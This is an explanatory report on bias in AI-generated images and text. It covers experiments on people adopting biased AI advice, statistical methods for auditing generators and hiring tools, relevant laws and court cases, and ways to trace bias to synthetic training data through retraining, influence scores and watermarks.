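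In the first experiment, of 169 psychology students, those given AI advice got 2.2 of these ten images wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The second and third experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, each had a second phase. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed this kind of image.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI advice and then alone | 35% | 18% |
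| Experiment 2, alone in both phases | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, AI advice and then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, alone and then AI advice | 7% | 37% |

After the advice stopped, people still made the AI's mistake several times as often as people who had never received the advice. They also showed the bias on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.9 of five such images in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for the others.

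Neither experience with the task nor awareness of the AI's errors gave people much protection. In the third experiment, people who had first done the task correctly by themselves made the AI's mistake as soon as they received its advice. In the second experiment, 58% of the advised group noticed that the AI made errors, as did 81% of all participants in the third. But people's responses to the advice varied widely. In the first experiment, the spread in the advised group's number of errors was larger than the average, which suggests that many people ignored the bad advice and a minority followed it most of the time.

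Vicente and Matute conclude that biased advice can influence people in the long term, but the experiments cannot show that because the second phase was part of the same session. The participants may have learned a wrong rule, or just needed time to start looking carefully again. The bias also concerned coloured cells, not groups of people. A recruiter who has been told about discrimination for years may react differently from a student doing an unfamiliar task.

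A later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, reports that such a warning makes people less likely to acquire the bias. It also describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. So the effect probably occurs outside the laboratory, although that case did not involve bias against a social group.

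### The missing link to real outcomes

Xu and colleagues cite a study of real hiring by Wiles and colleagues, in which algorithmic help with writing résumés made job seekers more likely to be hired. The wording of a résumé can therefore affect whether someone gets a job, but Xu and colleagues' summary of the study does not cover whether some groups benefited more than others.

Direct evidence also shows that a deployed screening tool treated racial groups differently. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. The tool's recommendations had an adverse impact on Black applicants for 10.6% of the positions, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), 40,000 more applications from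 Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the tool had recommended them as often as those from the most favoured group. The differences disappeared when the researchers pooled all the positions, because a tool that favours a group for one kind of job can disadvantage it for another.

The study observed this disadvantage in real people, but it was not about generated content. It does suggest how widely a preference like the one Xu and colleagues found could affect applicants. People who applied for several jobs through this vendor were more likely to be rejected everywhere than if each employer had decided independently. If many employers used the same language model to screen résumés, applicants whose writing it rated poorly could face the same higher risk.

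For generated content, researchers have observed the steps separately. Gemma described women's needs less directly than men's in summaries of real notes, large models chose their own summaries over those written by real job seekers, and people in experiments changed their choices after seeing biased pictures or advice. It is still an inference that a particular woman received less care, or a particular applicant lost a job, because of such content. The inference is plausible, and for care notes researchers could test it fairly easily by giving care managers either the male or the female version of Gemma's summaries and comparing how many hours of help they recommend.

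## Testing a generator's output for bias

Anyone who can use a generator can test its output for skew. The arithmetic is simple, and most mistakes come from the choice of prompts or the labelling of the outputs.

### Counting who appears

Suppose a textbook publisher needs pictures of chemists, and women make up 40% of the chemists in its country. The publisher first collects real prompts from its illustrators, such as "a chemist in a lab, watercolour". Before generating anything, it decides how many pictures to make, how to label them and which baseline to use, because choosing the baseline afterwards would let it pick the most flattering one. It then generates 100 pictures with the image generator's default settings, each in a new session so that earlier requests cannot influence later ones, and finds that 20 of them show women.

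Another 100 pictures would probably give a slightly different number. The usual 95% interval for a share $\hat p$ among $n$ pictures is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.20 \pm 0.078,$$

or about 12% to 28%. All of that lies below 40%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The skew against the workforce is 20 points, give or take 8. Against equal shares it would be 30 points, with the same margin.

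The publisher could not have drawn this conclusion from only 20 pictures, four of them of women. Statisticians prefer the *Wilson interval* for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. Here it runs from 8% to 42%, which includes 40%. If none of the 20 pictures showed a woman, the simple formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval would be 0% to 16%.

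Both formulas assume that the pictures are independent draws. If the publisher made ten pictures from each of ten prompts, and all 20 women came from two of the prompts, it has learned much less about prompts in general than it would have from 100 independent pictures. An interval based on the ten prompts' separate shares would run from 0% to about 50%. The publisher could narrow that interval by adding prompts, but not by making more pictures from the same ten.

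An audit of many occupations will also flag some by chance, as with the word counts in the recommendation letters. A common remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $0.05k/m$ instead of 0.05. This limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported findings to about 5%.

### Labelling people who do not exist

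A person in a generated picture has no actual gender or ethnicity, so a label records only how the person looks to a human or a program. Two people from different countries may well disagree about someone's apparent ethnicity. An auditor can allow for this by writing "appears to be a woman", offering the label "unclear", having at least two people label each picture, and reporting how often they disagree. Software that labels everyone either "man" or "woman" hides this uncertainty and leaves out non-binary people.

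Labelling errors can shift the result in either direction. Let $s$ be the share of women whom the software labels as women, and $f$ the share of men whom it labels as women. If it reports a share $q$, the corrected share is

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

If the software mislabels 10% of each gender, a reported 20% share of women means that the true share is only 12.5%. If it mislabels 20% of the women but only 2% of the men, the true share is 23%. The interval of 12% to 28% doesn't account for these errors, because it measures only chance variation. But the publisher can calculate how bad the labels would have to be to overturn its finding. For the true share to be 40%, the software would have to label half of the women as men and no men as women, which a quick look at the pictures should reveal.

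A small check of the software may give only a rough estimate of its accuracy for the rarer group. If only ten of 50 checked pictures show women and the software gets two of those ten wrong, its estimated accuracy for women is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 49% to 94%.

### Prompts, updates and hidden rewriting

Researchers often use prompts like "a photo of the face of a chemist" because a large, clear face is easy to label. Few people would illustrate a textbook with such close-ups, and a picture of a whole laboratory may show a different mix of people. Such prompts are useful for finding a generator's default, but an audit of what users see needs prompts from users, in the languages they write in.

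If the product rewrites prompts before the image model receives them, the audit measures the combined effect of the rewriting and the model. This is appropriate for studying what users see, but an auditor can learn little from it about the image model alone. A developer interface may skip the rewriting, so an auditor who tests through it could get different results from one who uses the app. It helps to test through the same interface as users and to save the rewritten prompt if the product shows it.

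Companies can also replace a model, or the instructions for rewriting, without changing the product's name, so an audit result describes the product only as it was when tested. Balestri's comparison of Gemini and GPT Image, for example, gives the exact day he tested them. An auditor who collects pictures over several weeks should check whether the first and last batches show similar results before combining them.

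### Changing only the person's group

Counting works when the prompt leaves the person's group open. When a model scores, selects or writes about a particular person, the auditor can use a paired test. Economists developed this method to test human employers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known example, a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés that were identical except for the names. Résumés with distinctively White names received substantially more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

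Suppose an auditor gives a screening tool 200 résumés, each in a man's and a woman's version. These are invented results.

| | Woman's version shortlisted | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version shortlisted | 70 | 22 |
| Man's version rejected | 8 | 100 |

The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. Here it is (22 + 8)/200 = 15%, with a Wilson interval from 11% to 21%. The flip rate ignores direction, so the auditor also has to compare the 22 flips that favoured the man with the 8 that favoured the woman. McNemar's test, which uses only these 30 pairs, gives a p-value of about 0.02.

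Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. The tool shortlisted the men's versions of 92 résumés and the women's versions of 78. If the résumés had come from 400 unrelated people, the same difference would have had a p-value of about 0.16, because some of it could have come from differences in qualifications. A tool can also react to gender and still satisfy the 80% rule, as this one does, since 78 is 85% of 92.

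Some flips may have nothing to do with gender, because a language model can give different answers to the same résumé. The auditor can measure this by submitting identical copies. If 12% of those flip, most of the 15% is noise. But noise should favour men and women about equally, so it would not easily explain a split of 22 flips to 8. A first name can also suggest age, class or religion as well as gender, so several names per group are better than one.

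Generated text usually contains no decision that could flip, so testers count something instead, such as words about ability in a letter or diagnoses in a care summary, and average the difference within pairs. Generating several outputs per version reduces the noise, but the pair remains the unit of analysis, so ten letters about each of 30 applicants still give a sample of 30.

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, built an automated paired test for software that ranks job applicants. For each of five jobs, language models wrote 100 résumés with no sign of the applicant's identity, then nine more versions of each that added details such as a woman's name, an older age or a disability. A separate program ranked the résumés, and the top ten made the shortlist. The added details changed whether a résumé was shortlisted in 1.6% to 3.2% of cases (the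 "flip rate"), below the researchers' 5% limit. Of 90 results on nine measures, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed.

The flip rate is low here mainly because most candidates were never near the shortlist. A rate of 3.2% means 16 changes among 500 candidates, with eight people dropping off the shortlist and eight others replacing them. Since the shortlist had only 50 places, about one in six shortlisted people lost their place because of details that should not have mattered. The researchers also measured the share of people who stayed on the shortlist, which ranged from 84% to 92% and reflects this effect better than the flip rate.

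The rankings also could not reveal a penalty applied equally to everyone in a group. The program ranked each version of a résumé only against the same version of the others, so older women with a disability competed only with each other. If the software took the same number of points off all their scores, their order, the flip rate and the shortlist would not change. Only a comparison of raw scores could reveal the penalty, and those scores rose very slightly in all nine versions. Real applicants compete in one pool, and a test of a tool in use should rank them that way.

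The results also cannot show which detail caused a change, because every version changed at least two things at once. Yashwant and colleagues present all this as a worked example of their method, not as evidence about any product.

### Searching for prompts that expose a skew

Auditors can only test the prompts they think of, but a language model can look for others. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* uses a language model to write prompts that sound neutral but lead an image generator to draw mostly people from one group (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025).

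The search builds a prompt one token at a time. The language model, which has instructions not to mention gender, proposes several continuations. Small classifiers read the image generator's internal activity and estimate how likely each continuation is to produce, say, a man. The search keeps the continuations with the highest values of

$$\log P(\text{prompt}) + \lambda \log P(\text{man} \mid \text{prompt})$$

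and repeats the process. The first term favours natural language, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on the skew. Without the first term, a search can end up with gibberish. An older method that the researchers tested produced "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody".

The researchers tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on two versions that others had altered to reduce bias, one by fine-tuning and one, called DiffLens, by adjusting the model during generation. Each method supplied 100 prompts. After removing those that revealed the gender, they generated ten pictures for each remaining prompt.

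| Source of the prompts | Men, original model | Men, fine-tuned version | Men, DiffLens version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing set written by people | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Automated search for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The first row shows how an average can mislead. Plitsis and colleagues explain that the original model drew 53% men because the set mixes occupations that produce mostly men with others that produce mostly women, and the skews cancel out. The fine-tuned version drew 49% men and was actually balanced on such prompts, but the search still found prompts for which three quarters of its pictures showed men.

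Small additions to a prompt had large effects on the share of men pictured, which an auditor who tested only job titles would miss. The prompt "scientist" produced 65% men in the original model, and adding "with intense focus" raised this to 95%. Adding "focusing intently" to "artist" raised the share from 58% to 79%.

The search was less successful for other groups. In the original model, it raised women's share to 66%, compared with 47% for prompts written by people. In the fine-tuned version, it reached only 42%, while the human-written prompts produced 51%. In both altered versions, it also failed to raise the share of Black people above what the human-written prompts produced. The paper's statement that the search increases the frequency of every group is true only for the original model.

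Some of the prompts also specify or imply gender when they should be neutral. One describes a doctor committed to "her" patient's well-being, and another describes an engineer in a red dress with a pearl. A generator that draws women in these cases is following the prompts.

The search finds bad cases but does not measure how common they are, so its 91% figure is not an estimate of what users see. It is most useful for checking a remedy, because a developer who has balanced the output for 50 job titles can test whether it stays balanced when prompts are more detailed. The search requires access to the generator's internal activity, so outsiders cannot run it on most commercial products. They could run it on an open model and try the resulting prompts on a closed one, but the same words may not skew both.

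### Cars for women and laptops for men

A picture can also carry a stereotype even if it shows no people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) had five image generators draw eight kinds of object, including cars, laptops and sofas. For each object, one prompt named only the object, and nine others added a group, as in "car for women, one product only, no people". Each generator made 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, recorded eight attributes of each picture, such as the object's colour.

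The first measure compares the objects generated for a group with those generated from the neutral prompt, and the second compares groups with each other. Both use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 if two sets of pictures have the same mix of, say, colours and 1 if they have no colour in common. The third measure, concentration, is 0 if every colour is equally common and 1 if all the pictures have the same colour.

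On the second measure, the body type of cars scored the maximum of 1 for gender. Pictures for men mostly showed sedans, and pictures for women showed compact cars or hatchbacks. Objects from neutral prompts were most like those for middle-aged people (an average divergence of 0.222) and White people (0.234), and least like those for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). Two batches of 20 pictures would differ somewhat even if they came from the same prompt, so the researchers tested whether each difference from the neutral prompt was larger than random shuffling would produce. About 75% of the 360 differences were statistically significant at the 1% level.

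Some results involved more than colour schemes. Imagen 4 and Flux 2 Pro generated menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women", and GPT Image-1 put slogans such as "Black is Beautiful" on cups for Black people.

In 852 cases, all 20 pictures had the same value for an attribute. For example, all 20 laptops that Flux generated for women were rose gold. Choi and colleagues describe this as 26.6% of the combinations of object, model and group, but there are only 400 such combinations, even including the neutral prompts. The percentage is correct only if each of the eight attributes is counted separately, which gives 3,200 cases. One attribute is whether the background contains text, and 20 pictures without background text don't show a stereotype.

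The labels seem fairly reliable. A team member who had not worked on the extraction checked 1,040 of them and agreed with 92.3%. High variety is harder to interpret, because Stable Diffusion XL's pictures were among the most varied, but 56.4% of them broke the instructions by showing people or more than one product.

Choi and colleagues also tried adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to some of the most skewed prompts. Differences between groups fell by 31% on average, but with GPT Image-1 they fell because the images became less varied overall, and the cars for men and women converged on nearly the same design. Flux improved on both group differences and overall variety. An auditor who used only one of these measures could have mistaken GPT Image-1's result for Flux's.

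The study did not measure what people want, such as how many women prefer rose gold laptops. Someone who types "laptop for women" is asking for some kind of difference. The study can therefore show that a generator reacts to a group's name, and how uniformly, but not that it exaggerates real preferences. Some of the prompts, such as "sofa for White people", are also probably rare in actual use.

### When a model writes the test

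Writing thousands of matched résumés by hand is slow, so auditors increasingly have language models do it. This can distort the test if the tool under audit is also a language model, since many large models favor their own summaries over those written by people.

Much of this self-preference cancels out in a paired test if the same model wrote both versions, but not if it contributed more to one than the other. Suppose a tool gives generated text 10 extra points and takes 4 points off women's résumés. If the men's résumés are human originals and the women's are model rewrites of them, the women score 6 points higher, and the audit shows a bias against men instead of women. Self-preference can also hide a bias by pushing every score close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference.

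Yashwant and colleagues recommend that one model write the résumés and a model from a different family judge them. An auditor cannot choose the model inside an employer's tool, only the one that writes the résumés. The advice is sensible, but the researchers did not test it in their example, where the ranking program does not generate text. It may also be insufficient, because a judge from a different family is not necessarily neutral. In the hiring experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. An auditor with enough time could have two models each write a set of résumés and see whether the measured bias depends on the writer. It is simpler to start with résumés written by people and use ordinary software to replace only the names and pronouns.

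A model that adds an identity to a résumé may also change the qualifications by accident. Yashwant and colleagues propose to detect this by checking whether the résumé's match with the job has changed, but they measure the match with the same program that does the ranking. A lower score could therefore mean either that the résumé became worse or that the program is biased. People who compare the two versions without seeing the names could determine whether the résumé became worse.

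### What the law requires

Legal duties to test for bias mostly concern decisions about people, especially hiring. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the city's Local Law 144 the first such law in the United States. Since July 2023, the law has required employers who screen candidates with an automated tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

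DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out what the audit must contain. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how often it scores them highly, then divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The results are called *impact ratios*, and the 80% rule uses the same comparison. The audit does not cover age or disability.

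The law covers tools that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", as quoted by the auditing company Holistic AI. A chatbot that gives a résumé 87 out of 100 could fall under this definition, but a generated biography or a picture for a job advertisement almost certainly does not. A generated summary of an application is a less clear case. The city's rules also limit the law to employers who rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion or use it to overrule a human conclusion. The law probably would not cover a recruiter who reads a slanted summary along with everything else.

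Enforcement has been weak, and in December 2025 the state comptroller called it "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. Penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day may start to matter more. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

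Two state laws go further in some respects. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has since January 2026 prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. Its definition of AI includes generative AI, so the law could cover a slanted AI-generated summary. The law does not require an audit, though an employer can hardly know whether the effect is discriminatory without some kind of test. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits, but courts may consider an employer's bias tests as evidence.

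The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps against them. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs, which is the feedback loop described earlier. Because the duty applies to data of any origin, it covers synthetic résumés in a hiring tool's training set, which Local Law 144 does not require anyone to inspect. An image generator does not fall under the duty merely because most of the doctors it depicts are men. The Act, adopted in 2024, originally applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for recruitment tools.

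The court case *Mobley v. Workday* may influence employers more than any of these audits. Job applicants accuse the software company Workday of discriminating by race, sex, age and disability. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed claims under California law to go ahead, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In two filings on 10 November, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for broader classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

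The three Workday features at issue compare résumés with job postings, measure how well an application fits, and find past applicants for recruiters. All three sort people, and the dispute is not about text they generated. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its features scored most of the people who joined the case. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the case data does not include it. A paired test would not need that data. An auditor with access to the features could change the graduation dates on a set of résumés and compare the scores. This would show whether signs of age affect the scores, but not which of the 15,000 people were affected.

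## Tracing a bias back to synthetic data

An audit of a model's output can show that it treats groups differently, but several causes can produce the same difference. Suppose a recruitment agency fine-tunes a language model to sort biographies by profession. People wrote 14,000 of the training biographies and a generator wrote another 6,000. In a test, the model recognises 80% of the female nurses and 60% of the male ones, an equal opportunity gap of 20 points. (All figures about this agency are invented.)

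The agency suspects that the generated biographies caused the bias. But the original model may have linked nursing with women before the fine-tuning, or the human-written biographies may include very few male nurses. Any of these causes would lead to the same wrong answers, so the agency cannot identify the source by testing the output further.

Retraining the model without the generated biographies gives the strongest evidence, because it changes the suspected cause and measures the result. Estimating how much each biography influenced a mistake takes less computation but is less reliable. If the agency doesn't know which biographies came from a generator, it also needs metadata, watermarks or detection software, which can show where a text came from but not what the model learned from it.

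### Retraining with and without the synthetic data

The agency could train the original model on the 14,000 human biographies alone. That removes the generated text but also reduces the amount of training data, which could affect the gap too. Training another model on 20,000 human biographies would separate the two effects.

| Training data | Female nurses recognised | Male nurses recognised | Gap |
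|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 human | 79% | 67% | 12 points |
| 20,000 human | 81% | 70% | 11 points |
| 14,000 human and 6,000 generated | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

Here, using generated biographies instead of human ones added 9 points to the gap, and the other 11 points have a different cause. Discarding the generated text would narrow the gap, but male nurses would still be at a disadvantage.

Two training runs on the same data can also give different gaps, because the order of the examples and other random choices vary. If the gap has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ points, so a difference of 9 could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each kind reduces the standard error to $4\sqrt{2/5} \approx 2.5$ points, and a difference of 9 is then unlikely to be due to chance.

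Testing several shares of generated text, as Li and colleagues did, makes the result more convincing, because a gap that widens steadily as the share rises from 0 to 50% is harder to attribute to a quirk of one dataset. The agency can also learn how much generated text it can use before the harm becomes noticeable. To narrow down the cause further, it could remove only the generated biographies of nurses, or keep them and balance the genders.

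Synthetic data may have contributed to a gap even if the gap stays the same after retraining without that data, because the model may learn the same thing from the remaining data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in small language models. A model trained on Wikipedia learned 20.5% of the facts that its training data supported. The researchers then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact the model had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. A model trained on the rest still learned 17.3%. Removing a grammatical construction had a much larger effect. Without sentences like "I'm not playing anymore", accuracy on that construction fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

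If the human-written biographies are enough to teach the agency's model that nurses are women, removing the generated ones may do little to reduce the bias. The agency could then train a model on the generated biographies alone to see whether they also produce the bias.

Testing five shares with five runs each would take 25 training runs, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a leading language model. Even with small models, Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), including failed runs.

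If a developer publishes a copy of the model from each training stage, anyone can compare the copies to find where a skew changed, without retraining the model. Gadhia and colleagues compared these copies for OLMo 3 and found that each stage after the main training raised the odds again that the model would portray a worker as female. Each of these stages changed both the data and the training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any synthetic data.

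### Estimating the influence of each example

*Training data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The agency could start with a male nurse whom the model labelled "physician" and rank all 20,000 training biographies by how much each contributed to that mistake. If generated biographies made up 30% of the training set but 80% of the top 100, the agency would have good reason to examine them first.

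Most of these methods try to predict what would happen if the developer removed one example and retrained the model. The best-known method, the *influence function*, does this without retraining:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is the output to be explained, and $L$ is the model's error. The gradient $\nabla L$ measures how the error would change if each model weight increased slightly. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average training error, which determines how far the weights would move if $z$ were removed. A positive score means that removing $z$ would make the model worse at producing $z'$, so $z$ supported that output.

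Suppose a model has only two weights, and we leave out $H$ for simplicity. If the output's gradient is (2, 1) and a biography's gradient is (1, 1), the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so the biography supported the output. A biography with the gradient (1, −3) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1, so it worked against the output.

Many biographies would support any answer about a nurse simply because they resemble the text. The agency can remove much of this effect by comparing the wrong answer with the right one:

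$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, \text{physician}) - I(z, \text{nurse})$$

Biographies with a high value favoured "physician" over "nurse" for this man. Sindlinger and colleagues found this kind of comparison essential for some types of grammar. The comparison requires the right answer, which an auditor of a classifier usually knows.

The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, but developers rarely train a neural network that far. Standard adjustments make the calculation possible, but the result no longer estimates the effect of removing an example. The matrix $H$ is also too large to compute for a language model, so software approximates it. Even the true effect of removing one example can vary between training runs.

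Influence scores can miss the effect of a group, which is probably their most serious problem for synthetic data. If 500 generated biographies all describe a nurse as "she" in nearly the same words, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because 499 remain. Each may get a score close to zero even if removing all 500 would narrow the gap considerably. Adding up the scores does not solve this, because the total can still be tiny.

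Sindlinger and colleagues tested how often three such methods find the right examples. They first confirmed by retraining that a model had learned something from a known set of sentences. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from that set. These are the best results for their largest models.

| What the model had learned | Top ten sentences with that property |
|---|---|
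| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, when trained on a general collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, when trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

The second row is closest to the agency's problem, because the model has to learn which gendered word goes with which person. A keyword search found the right sentences every time there, but this only works if the auditor already knows which words to look for. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could also help a model learn to write "himself" after "boy".

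The results for facts suggest another possible error. In the Wikipedia model, one method returned sentences that mentioned only one half of the fact about two thirds of the time, and sentences with both halves 19% of the time. For a male nurse, such a method might similarly return biographies that mention men or nursing but never connect the two.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores matched poorly with what happened when researchers removed or reweighted examples in a language model's training data. The agency should therefore treat a ranking as a list of candidates and check it by retraining. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this check for 15 points of grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, removing the most influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number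 at random. The check took about 5,700 GPU-hours, which offsets much of the computing time that attribution saves.

Some tools presented as attribution find the training passages most similar to an output, without estimating whether those passages influenced it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that does this because influence functions would take too much computing at that scale. If the agency's model wrote a stereotyped biography, such a system would find similar ones in the training data, whether or not they had any effect. Attribution methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose the one that supports a preferred conclusion. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the method before seeing any results.

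### How a model learns generated examples

Researchers can also record how a model's answers change during training. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) uses three measures for each example. Confidence is the average probability the model gives to the correct label during training. Variability is the standard deviation of that probability, and correctness is the share of checks at which the model gets the label right. If the model gives "nurse" probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for a nurse's biography after each of three rounds of training, its confidence is 0.6 and its variability is about 0.24.

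Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard, and those with high variability are ambiguous. Lago and colleagues compared human examples with ones generated by several open models. For both sentiment and emotion identification, most of the generated datasets were easier to learn than the human one. They were also less useful for training. Classifiers trained on four of the generated sentiment datasets correctly labeled 38% to 43% of a human-written test set, compared with 58% for a classifier trained on human text.

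The study did not test social bias or trace an error to its source, but the agency could use the same measures to look for clues. If generated biographies of nurses were easy to learn from the start while human-written biographies of male nurses stayed hard, the model might be learning too narrow a picture of a nurse from the generated ones. The agency would still need to retrain the model to confirm this, because biographies of male nurses could be hard to learn simply because they are rare. Recording the measures takes little extra work, since the software can do it during a training run that the agency needs anyway.

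### Metadata and watermarks

All of these methods require knowing which examples are synthetic, except attribution, which works without that information but can't then trace a bias to the synthetic data. The best record of *provenance* is a developer's log of the generator, prompt and date for each example. Text and pictures collected from the web come without such a log.

A generator can attach signed metadata to a file, stating which tool made it and when. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and it no longer matches if someone alters the file or the metadata. C2PA is an industry standard for such metadata in pictures, video and some other files.

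Metadata is easy to lose, however, because it is stored alongside the content. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites and editing programs remove it when someone uploads or saves a picture. Pasting a generated biography into a staff page copies only the words. Crawling software often extracts only the main text of a page, and image training usually starts by converting each file to plain pixels. Someone tracing a bias can therefore treat a valid signature as good evidence of origin, but can infer almost nothing from a missing one.

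A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. In a text watermarking method called Gumbel-max, the software uses a secret key and the last few words to calculate a number $R$ between 0 and 1 for every possible next word. It picks the word with the highest value of $R^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that word. Suppose "she" has a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1. If $R$ is 0.5 for "she" and 0.9 for "he", the values are about 0.46 and 0.35, so the software writes "she". If $R$ for "he" is 0.95 instead, the value for "he" is about 0.60, so the software writes "he".

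Averaged over many keys, this method picks "she" 90% of the time, which matches the probability the model assigned. But with a fixed key, the same prompt always gives the same text. A thousand requests for "a biography of a nurse" would give a thousand copies of one biography, all with the same gender. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by switching at random between two keys. SynthID, the watermark in Google's Gemini, avoids it.

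Someone with the key can recalculate $R$ for each word in a text and add up $-\ln(1-R)$. Without a watermark, each word contributes 1 on average, so 100 words usually score between 80 and 120. A score of 150 would be very unlikely by chance. Heavy rewriting or translation can remove the signal because it replaces the chosen words.

### Watermark traces in a trained model

A model trained on watermarked text can pick up a slight preference for the words that the watermark's key favoured. Sander and others reported this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), where "radioactive" means that the text leaves a detectable trace. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), they could detect the trace with high confidence (a p-value below $10^{-5}$) even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination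 Through Watermarking* (2025) adds that the trace's strength also depends on the model's size and the fine-tuning method.

The newer TextSeal study tested three watermarks, including SynthID. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to maths problems, and the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 2,000 to 2,400 of these solutions per watermark. They then fed the solutions back to the smaller model and recorded the word it rated most likely at each point. For all three watermarks, these words matched the secret key far more often than expected by chance.

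This test could determine whether text from a particular generator entered a training set, which is usually the hardest step for an outsider. But it requires the watermark's secret key, so in practice the company that runs the generator has to cooperate. This version also requires access to the suspect model and the suspected training text. All the training text in this experiment carried a watermark, whereas a web crawl contains text from many generators, much of it unmarked.

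A trace in the agency's model would prove that the model had learned from the generator's text, but not that this text caused the gap. To establish the cause, the agency would still have to compare models trained with and without the text.

Watermarked images can also leave a trace in a model trained on them. *BitMark* (2025) describes an image watermark that passed to a second generator of the same design after it was fine-tuned on marked images. The test detected the watermark in 99.7% of the second generator's images, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The paper also cites work in which watermarks failed to pass between latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, apparently because the compression and added noise in their training remove the signal. The absence of a watermark in such a model's images is therefore only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on marked images.

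### Detecting generated text without a mark

When there is no log, metadata or watermark, the remaining option is software that judges from the wording whether a model wrote a text. It makes two kinds of error. Its *sensitivity* is the share of generated texts that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. If both are known, the same correction as for mislabelled pictures gives the true share of generated text in a collection:

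$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

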